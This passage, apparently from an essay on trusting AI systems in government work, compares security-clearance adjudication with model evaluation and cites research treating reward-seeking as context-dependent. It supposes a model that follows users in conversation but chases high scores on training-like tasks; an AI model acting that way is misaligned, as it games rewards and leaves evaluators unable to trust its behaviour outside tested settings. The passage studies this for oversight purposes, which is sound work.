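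This kind of evidence would be better than anything in a clearance file, but it would apply to fewer situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A model might follow users' wishes in ordinary conversation but pursue a high score on tasks that look like its training. Adjudicators can use an applicant's unpaid taxes to judge how she is likely to handle secrets because they assume, under the whole-person concept, that both reflect one character. Nobody has shown that a model has a character in that sense, and Lindsey's remark about narrow contexts suggests that it may not. Until someone does, an agency that has tested a model as a summarizer has little basis for trusting it to choose which reports an analyst sees.
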